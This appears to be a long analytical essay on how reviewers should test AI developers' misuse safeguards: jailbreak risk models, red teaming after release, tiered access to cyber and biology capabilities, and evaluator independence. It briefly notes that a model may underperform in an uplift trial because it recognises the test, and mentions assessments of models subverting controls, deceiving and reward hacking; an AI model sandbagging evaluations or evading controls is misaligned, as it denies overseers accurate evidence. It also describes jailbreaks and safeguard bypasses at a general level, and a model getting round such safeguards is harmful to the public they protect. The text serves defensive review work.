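The fifth assumption depends on what else is available. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some safeguards can be broken quickly and cheaply, so a person blocked by one assistant could try another. Clymer and colleagues let their red team use other AI models, which partly addresses this problem.

Competitors with weaker safeguards also complicate the baseline. If another company's assistant already gives attackers a 5% chance of success, releasing a second one may add almost no risk. Every developer could make that argument, even though their products together cause a serious risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) therefore assesses both the risk its models add to that from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A reviewer should ask for both, since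 a low added risk may only mean that other companies' safeguards are bad.

### Responding after release

Because safeguards can weaken after release, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working for as long as the assistant is available. Its members can spend months on an attack, search the internet for methods and buy jailbreaks on black markets, just as an attacker could. The developer would use their findings to update its risk estimate and improve the safeguards before the risk reaches the threshold, or restrict access if that fails.

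To check whether the response would be fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a universal jailbreak on a chosen day. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times. Once the jailbreak is found, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards, and novices who are partway through keep their progress and advance more quickly. The researchers ran the simulation many times and tracked how the annual rate of expected damage changed.

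The risk rises gradually because even people with an unprotected assistant need time to finish. In the published example, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer promises a repair within one month, which leaves a reasonable margin of about two months to notice the problem. However, the three months comes from example inputs and isn't evidence about any real assistant.

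The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start, but a widely publicised jailbreak might change both. People who expect a quick repair also have a reason to collect as many answers as they can, and they keep those answers after the patch. The one-month promise therefore gives the most protection when attackers need new advice as problems arise, and much less when they can get everything they need in one session. A reviewer can at least test the promise by asking the developer to run a timed drill before release, using an invented jailbreak report.

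In 2025 Anthropic based its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on the expectation that attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. One day in five would still give an attacker 18 days of access in three months, although Anthropic also expected such jailbreaks to make the model's answers somewhat worse.

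By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become publicly available since its new safeguards began in May 2025. This is encouraging, but its bounty programme and outside red-teamers had found some privately, and those took longer to fix than the company had hoped. Anthropic also said a non-expert might be able to get a detailed plan in a single session and then work without the model, though it couldn't be confident either way. It still rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". Because that rating has no number attached, a reviewer can't tell how much slower the fixes would have to get before it changed.

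The bounty pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the whole budget of the novice that Clymer and colleagues describe. Someone who finds a jailbreak therefore has good reason to sell it to Anthropic instead of to one such novice, though they could earn more by selling it to many customers. On average, more than 100 hackers have taken part each month. But Anthropic now puts less emphasis on reviewing conversations after the event, because it found the results hard to act on. It depends more on people reporting jailbreaks, which attackers don't want to do.

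A developer may also be wrong about whether its safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon filters didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic wrote its February report during this period, and the report's published list of exemptions from the filters doesn't include these contractors.

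Access on that scale undermines an estimate that assumes every user faces the safeguards, even if nobody misused it. In the illustrative example, if one attempt in seven involved the unprotected assistant, the average success rate would rise from 1.5% to 2%. That would use up the whole margin even if the red team had measured the safeguards perfectly. A reviewer should ask for a list of every route to the model and for a test request to be sent through each one.

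### Where the calculation breaks down

The equations work best for long projects that need a lot of help. If an attacker needs only two or three answers, the total delay may be a few hours, and one lucky attempt can supply most of what they want. For example, help with a single software flaw may be enough for a serious cyberattack. In such cases, the red team's average time is a poor measure of the risk.

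The one-month response is too slow for harms that take only days, and the three-month warning in the simulation doesn't help either. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open question. The developer would have to rely on safeguards that work immediately, such as filters, or keep the capability away from most users.

When there are many routes to harm, the developer may measure E(r) on the wrong requests. For example, delaying an attacker by 100 hours on one route gives no protection if the attacker can switch to another that takes five hours.

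The inputs are also uncertain, even for harms that suit the equations. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Entering these scores as p_pre and p_none would be a mistake, because a score for a written plan isn't a chance of success. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic finds such results hard to translate into real-world risk because it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, and because experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters.

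Other recent work finds similar gaps. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that hands-on skill and variable biological data make it hard to set a credible baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the evidence on biological uplift as ambiguous and uneven across stages of the work, and warns that a model may do worse in an uplift trial because it recognises the trial. That would make p_pre too low. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that rapid development makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions, so there is little systematic data for E(r) either.

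Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is better than none. This is a fair answer to critics who would rely on intuition, which involves the same guesses but leaves them unstated. But Clymer and colleagues also advise caution when a safety case is highly sensitive to details of the uplift model. This limits their defence considerably, since developers are most likely to need the calculation when it is unclear whether the risk is acceptable. Choosing pessimistic inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, because if every input is pessimistic, a small risk may look large, and Clymer and colleagues worry about burdening companies with false alarms.

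A better response is to give each input a range. Murray and colleagues ask experts for each input's most likely value and a confidence interval, then draw thousands of random combinations to see how the final risk varies. The developer can then report how often the result exceeds the threshold and which input contributes most to the uncertainty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging such analyses by whether their assumptions are transparent, whether real data supports those assumptions, and how much the result changes when the inputs do.

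Ranges take a lot of work to produce. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. They have also tried using language models as estimators, which is quicker, but on at least one cyber scenario the models' estimates differed substantially from the human experts'. Random sampling also can't correct a mistake in the equations. If the calculation leaves out the extra people who are drawn to a new assistant, all of the thousands of results will too.

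Some researchers avoid giving a single figure for the remaining risk. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures how safeguards change the results of biology assistants, but reports interference with legitimate work separately from how selective the safeguards are. It doesn't treat either measurement as evidence of how likely misuse is. In comments on NIST guidance, GovAI argued against deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold, and preferred a broader approach that can include capability thresholds and adequate safeguards. GovAI's approach avoids false precision, but somebody still has to decide what counts as adequate. The uplift equations are useful for questioning that decision.

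Measuring the inputs more directly would help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should focus on uplift studies with human users. A trial on harmless stand-in tasks could compare three groups: people using conventional tools, people using the assistant without safeguards and people using it with safeguards. The third group would show how blocked users behave, including whether they change the order of their requests, try another assistant or give up. Occasional trials would also show whether the equations can predict the third group's results from the red team's times.

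## Giving different users different access to restricted capabilities

When delay gives little protection, a developer may have to withhold a capability from most users, including many who need it for legitimate work.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how a strict limit for everyone can keep useful capabilities from legitimate users. When the model came out in June 2026, its filters passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Until then, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: the company was worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without being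 trained for the task. Gene therapy researchers want that capability, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Loosening a limit for everyone would give attackers the same help as researchers. Because attackers and researchers may send identical requests, access tiers consider who is asking as well as what they ask for. Each tier has its own eligibility rules and safeguards, so a developer can fulfill a request from a vetted security team and refuse the same request from an anonymous account. This protection depends on how well the developer vets users, so reviewers have to test the vetting too.

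### Reviewers, early users and permanent tiers

Developers restrict access before a general release for different reasons, and the same phrase, "limited release", can describe any of them.

Reviewers need access to restricted capabilities to gather evidence, but that access should end when the review does. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI gave CAISI and the AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic promised US government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. Anthropic will also assign technical staff to work with the government's testers.

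Early access for defenders is meant to give them a head start. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too capable for general release, and in April 2026 gave it to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, under its Project Glasswing scheme. By June the organisations had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

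A head start helps outsiders only if the partners share what they learn. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their discoveries confidential, which critics said could leave smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In May Anthropic changed the rule to let partners warn others who might have the same weaknesses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

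With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic made restricted access a lasting arrangement, with a public version and a less restricted one for approved users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. It still held that view on 2 June, when it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. The safeguards were probably almost finished by 2 June, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch, but a reviewer should still ask which test results changed the company's judgement that week.

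### Anthropic's verification programmes

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the current pair, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send requests flagged by the cyber filters to Opus 4.8 and those flagged by the biology filters to Opus 5. People whose work these filters hinder can apply to a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme.

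Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. All three cover Mythos 5.2 and 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses), exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
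| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams with authority to test such systems |
| Evidence | Photo ID or business registration; a description of the work | The same, plus proof of the team's skill or standing | The same, plus an account of what Red Team Access doesn't allow them to do |
| Security controls the organisation must attest to | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic | Also single sign-on and protection against malware |
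| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval covers work on the user's own systems and independent bug hunting. A security firm needs separate approval to serve clients, and those clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without this approval, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

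By default, the programme requires users to let Anthropic retain their data for monitoring. The retention period for Mythos 5.2 is 30 days. Some organisations are exempt.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to more people than the word "restricted" suggests. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can apply, prove their identity with a photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and expect a decision in two days. Because this tier includes Mythos, reviewers should test its remaining safeguards in a separate red-team exercise.

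The Life Sciences Verification Program adjusts the biology safeguards and leaves the others in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then. By November, Anthropic was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

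Anthropic also gives some customers the results of Mythos's work without letting them send it requests. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. In Claude Security, a product for business customers, Mythos scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and a person has to approve each repair. The user can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This seems a sound way to reduce risk, but a list of flaws is still valuable to an attacker. The product is meant for scanning the customer's own code, so a reviewer should test what happens when a customer submits code that belongs to someone else.

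### OpenAI's programmes and published proposals

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for people who do more to show that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

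OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* lets organisations use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work, and only through staff who need access. They may not share login details, or sell access without written consent, and they must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorised use. False information on the application counts as a serious breach, and OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund. Organisations must also cover third parties' losses from forbidden use, with no cap, which gives a large firm a strong reason to supervise its staff but does much less to deter a criminal using a shell company. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can't prevent all misuse.

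A separate government tier covers defensive work for an approved government mission. Contractors may use it for that mission but not for their general business.

In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls. It concedes that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers with beneficial aims. An independent biologist has no obvious way to get access, whereas an independent security researcher can apply to either company's cyber programme. The difference is defensible, since a successful biological attack could be much harder to contain or reverse than a cyberattack.

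Researchers had proposed similar arrangements before these cyber programmes began. *Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes three approaches to a cyber capability, which are to promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. In its framework, the choice depends partly on how dangerous the capability is, but defenders should have priority even under the strictest approach. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological security, has proposed managed access for specialised biological AI tools.

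Anthropic's current limits nearly combine all three of the institute's approaches. Fable users may look for flaws in software, approved red teams may develop exploits, and no tier permits attacks that would destroy data on a large scale. Dividing capabilities this finely creates more boundaries for the developer to defend and for reviewers to test.

### Testing what each tier can do

A reviewer can turn the rules into a set of requests with an expected result for each tier. Anthropic's rules suggest a set like this:

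| Request | Public Fable | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Life sciences programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in the user's own source code | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| Check whether a reported flaw is real | May go to an Opus model | Serve | Serve | As for public Fable |
| Write an exploit for an authorised test | Send to an Opus model | Refuse | Serve | As for public Fable |
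| Design a protein for a new drug | Send to an Opus model | Biology safeguards apply | Biology safeguards apply | Serve |
| Wipe another company's backups | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The fourth row is easy to forget. A test with only cyber requests would not show whether a security firm's approval also switched off the biology filters.

The tested configuration also has to be the one users get. Anthropic's cyber programme covers four models in three tiers, or 12 combinations, and customers reach them through subscriptions, Anthropic's own interface, several cloud services and other companies' platforms. A wrong setting on one route could give a user the wrong tier. Such a mistake can last almost a year, as it did when 133 million contractor exchanges ran without bioweapon filters. The reviewer should run a few requests from the table through every combination and route, and reserve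 the long red-team exercises for the combinations most people use.

Published tests mostly cover the two extremes of access. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic measured Mythos's abilities with its cyber safeguards off and commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable's safeguards. The three cyber tiers introduced the following month fall between those settings. Neither set of results shows how hard it would be for someone with Defense Access to get help reserved for a red team.

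### Testing whether restricted abilities reach the public

Developers have published more evidence on this question than on any other part of tiered access. The simplest method is to run the same tasks on both versions. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's cyber scores were close to Opus 4.8's, as they should be if Opus is answering. A much higher Fable score would suggest that some restricted ability was getting through.

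That comparison covers only ordinary requests, so the reviewer also needs people to attack the public version. One outside partner tried harmful single-message cyber requests on Fable 5, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test, according to Anthropic. The second result deserves more weight, because a serious attacker wouldn't stop at single messages and known techniques.

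When someone finds a bypass, the reviewer has to determine what it enables an attacker to do. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

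Comparing the output with that of weaker models is a good method, but this comparison covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. If researchers try a bypass on easy flaws, they will get answers weaker models could also give. To find out whether the bypass gave access to Mythos's special abilities, a reviewer would have to use it on tasks that only Mythos can do.

Reviewers also need to test Opus 4.8, which answers in place of the public version when a request is blocked, because an attacker can still use those answers. The automated attacks that SC Media described succeeded against Opus 4.8 about ten times as often as against Fable 5. The newer Opus 5.5 is more capable. Anthropic reports that without safeguards it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a set of cyber tasks, compared with 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Much of the restricted ability therefore exists in a model that anyone can use, behind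 that model's own safeguards. A reviewer who concentrated on Fable and Mythos could miss the easier route through Opus.

### Checking who gets in

Written eligibility rules do little good if staff approve people who don't meet them. A reviewer should take a random sample of approved and rejected applications and decide each one again using the information on file. If the developer's leadership agrees, the reviewer can also submit invented applications, including some that the rules clearly exclude. Neither Anthropic's programme rules nor OpenAI's terms provide for an outsider to check approvals in this way.

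Anthropic asks for evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register, and usually won't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. It also enforces some rules through software, such as blocking a group of users on its developer platform from the programme until their access keys meet the requirements. But an applicant only has to attest that it carries out background checks. The reviewer could ask 20 approved firms for proof of these checks, and if several couldn't provide it, the developer would have to stop counting the checks as a safeguard.

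An eligibility rule also has to depend on something the developer can check. The export controls of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later won approval to restore some access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July. A reviewer should ask what facts each rule depends on and how quickly the developer could apply a new rule to existing users.

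### Checking whether anyone notices misuse

People with restricted access may misuse it, lose their login details or lend them to others. A small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group belonged to a private online forum and had used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment.

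The case is stronger evidence about access controls than about monitoring for misuse. Filters that look for cyberattacks would have had nothing to flag if the group made no such requests. But a developer that knew who its 50 partners were should have been able to spot strangers using the model, whatever they asked. The incident also involved a vendor, so a reviewer should include contractors and suppliers when listing who can reach the restricted version.

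The most direct check is a drill in which a staff member at an approved organisation, with its agreement, sends requests that break the tier's rules but target a practice system, without telling the developer's monitoring team. The reviewer records how long the team takes to notice and then to suspend the account. In a second drill, somebody could use an approved account from an unfamiliar device. Two or three drills are too few to establish a detection rate, but a team that misses all of them has a serious problem.

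Monitoring is harder where the developer keeps no data. Anthropic plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store their own records, automated checks run on those records, and the customer does any human review by default. This should work well against a dishonest employee. But if the customer is the attacker, it would be reviewing its own misuse, so a pre-release reviewer needs to know which warnings still reach Anthropic. OpenAI may place extra restrictions on its most permissive cyber uses where it can't see what customers do, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

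### Checking whether legitimate users are served

Access tiers can fail the people they are meant to help both when they apply and after they are approved. Suppose 100 genuine defenders apply, the developer approves 80, and the filters still block 10% of the permitted requests those 80 send. If all 100 would send the same number of requests, the programme serves 72% of their legitimate requests, but a developer that tested only the filters would report 90%.

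Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals for permitted work, and says high demand has delayed its reviews for Red Team Access. Its rules give target times for decisions but don't include figures for how many applicants are approved, how many are rejected, or how often approved users are still blocked. A reviewer should ask for all three, broken down by the applicant's size and country. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher reports that Anthropic's programme accepted them at once, while OpenAI's refused them even though its identity check had succeeded. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. One complaint can't establish how common such refusals are, but it is a reason to ask whether rejected applicants can appeal to a person.

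On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the public version, scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the difference of about five points is a rough measure of how much the safeguards lower the score on that test.

### The case against tiers

Restricted access tends to favour large, established organisations. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It had roughly 200 partners, at most about 0.1% of that number. OpenAI's early participants included Bank of America, BlackRock, Citi and Cisco. The company also considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider field, which gives well-known firms a further advantage. A small hospital may face the same attackers but have no staff who could complete the application.

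Both companies have since opened their cyber programmes to individuals. Anthropic also lets small testing firms qualify if they have at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about their services and a recent work record, and it has promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These steps address part of the objection. Small organisations probably benefit more from products that deliver only results, since a hospital can benefit from a repair without employing anyone who could supervise the model.

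Privacy is a harder problem. Individuals have to hand over identity documents, and companies may have to let the developer keep records of the companies' unrepaired weaknesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that governments may now be able to see what safety monitoring collects. Anthropic promises to use the retained data only for safety, to log every time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. An auditor could verify the first two promises from the access logs and the third by searching for old records. Letting customers hold their own data would reduce the intrusion but make dishonest customers harder to catch.

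Stolen and shared accounts weaken any scheme based on identity, because the developer vets one person and another uses the model. A key that expires within seven days limits how long a thief can use it. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant login. Neither measure stops an approved user from passing on the model's answers or running requests for a friend, though the seat limits in the higher tiers reduce the number of people who could do this.

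Open-weight models may make access restrictions useful only temporarily. If the lag in open-weight models that the AI Security Institute measured in July also applied to Mythos Preview, the defenders who received it in April would have had a head start of about 4 to 7 months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

Restricting access for a few months is worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair software. But Anthropic reports that models now find flaws faster than organisations can confirm, disclose and repair them. The 10,000 flaws found by June are therefore a poor measure of how much safer anyone became, and a developer that defends restricted access as a head start should report how many its partners have repaired. Once attackers can download a comparable model, the restriction mainly burdens people who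 follow the rules.

### What could justify widening access

Anthropic has widened access in small steps. It first relaxed Opus 5's limit on finding flaws in source code. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but, Anthropic reports, substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic later allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws too, while still sending requests for exploits to an Opus model. Trying a looser limit first on a model that can do less damage is sensible, provided somebody measures the effects before the next step.

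Developers' published figures on such changes can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's, but the same announcement also described this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop came from permitting a new kind of work, so it doesn't show that the filters had become that much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. But a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests. To justify the wider limit, the developer should report how often the old and new safeguards miss harmful requests and refuse harmless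 ones, using the same requests for both, and how long an expert red team needed to break each.

A clean record in a small programme is limited evidence that a larger one would be safe. Suppose a developer has approved 200 users and found no misuse. By the statistical "rule of three", the true share of misusers could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 people among 100,000 users. This estimate assumes that the developer would have noticed any misuse, and that later applicants will be as trustworthy as the first 200, who were probably the easiest to vet. Detecting staged misuse in drills would support the first assumption. To test the second, the developer could admit new users in batches and compare each batch's record with the previous one's.

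The developer should also compare the capability with what people can already get elsewhere. If a freely downloadable model does nearly as well on the restricted tasks, giving a tier of users access adds less risk and helps defenders who now face better-equipped attackers. The reviewer should run that comparison on the hardest tasks, including long attacks. For biology, where a single success could be catastrophic, a similar score from a rival's model is a weaker reason to grant access.

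Before widening access, the developer should write down what would make it narrow access again, such as a critical jailbreak or a missed drill, and show that it can restrict one tier without cutting off the others. It can't take back exploits or laboratory advice that users have already received. Capabilities that can cause harm through a single answer therefore need stronger evidence before a tier opens than those that cause harm only after months of help.

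## Independence, publication and the release decision

Most of the evidence in a pre-release review stays secret, including the helpful-only model, the attack transcripts and the filter logs, so people outside the company have to rely on the reviewer's conclusions. A LessWrong post, *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, raises the idea that outside reviewers are useful partly because they can turn private evidence into conclusions that others can share.

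To judge a reviewer's conclusion, readers need to know who chose the questions, who paid for the work, who could edit or block the report, and what access the developer refused. The reviewer can usually disclose this without revealing anything sensitive about the model.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that developers themselves ran 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. The same outside groups appear in several developers' cards, and some get money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

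OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Apollo Research generally asks for a market rate. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates and does not let staff evaluate companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules remove the crudest incentives to favor a company, but a reviewer who wants another contract still has a reason to please it.

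Refusing payment doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reviewer still needs the developer's permission to see the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, since companies now choose their own. A developer that didn't choose or pay its reviewer would have less influence over the findings, but it could still restrict access. Government testers such as CAISI have their own funding, but they also depend on developers for access.

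Reviewers can also be biased towards finding danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people think advanced AI could be catastrophic. Reviewers should disclose such ties as they would a financial interest, though the ties don't make a finding wrong. Using several reviewers with different backgrounds also helps, provided they can publish their disagreements.

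### Who can edit or block the report

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work in non-commercial research and publications, but they need OpenAI's written approval before each publication. The company describes this approval step as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The contracts define confidential information broadly, including the terms of the agreement and the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't publicly released by the proposed publication date. Read literally, this definition keeps results from a helpful-only version confidential even after the public version comes out. Those are the results a reader most needs to judge a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

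The main proposal for stronger terms is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026. Its more than 100 signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of several evaluation organisations, who have a stake in better terms.

| Question | OpenAI's published terms, 2025 | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, 2026 |
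|---|---|---|
| Who controls the report? | OpenAI must approve it in writing | The evaluator has full editorial control |
| What can the developer remove? | Anything confidential, under a broad definition | Only what is necessary to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety |
| How long can this take? | The excerpts set no deadline | The redaction process must have a time limit |
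| Can the evaluator describe the terms? | The terms are confidential | Evaluators should disclose their terms and the access they received |
| What financial ties are acceptable? | Payment that doesn't depend on results | The same, but no ownership by the developer and no other significant business with it |
| What if the findings are unflattering? | The excerpts offer no specific protection | Protection against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding |

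The letter is about evaluators who work inside a company, while OpenAI's 2025 terms covered outside assessments in general. Embedded evaluators see more secrets, so a developer might reasonably want tighter controls on them. But the letter's main demands, editorial control and a limited right to redact, would also suit remote testing.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the approval requirement. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

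A developer's right to block reports makes the published ones less credible, even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't tell whether other reports exist. A reviewer can reduce this problem by announcing the review and its terms before starting work, so people will notice if no report appears.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Ten days later the company published its principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

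- Apollo Research is to place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look at whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would be able to detect this.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It will set its own priorities within agreed limits.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.
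- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help find and fix problems in training.

None of these projects tests whether the public safeguards stop misuse, so they are only indirectly relevant to most of the safety claims a pre-release reviewer checks. The terms still matter because other developers may copy them.

Goodfire's work looks the least like an independent assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

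Transluce gave the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work, and must approve the staff who take part. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A complete version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even without a fee.

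Apollo described similar limits. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the pilot.

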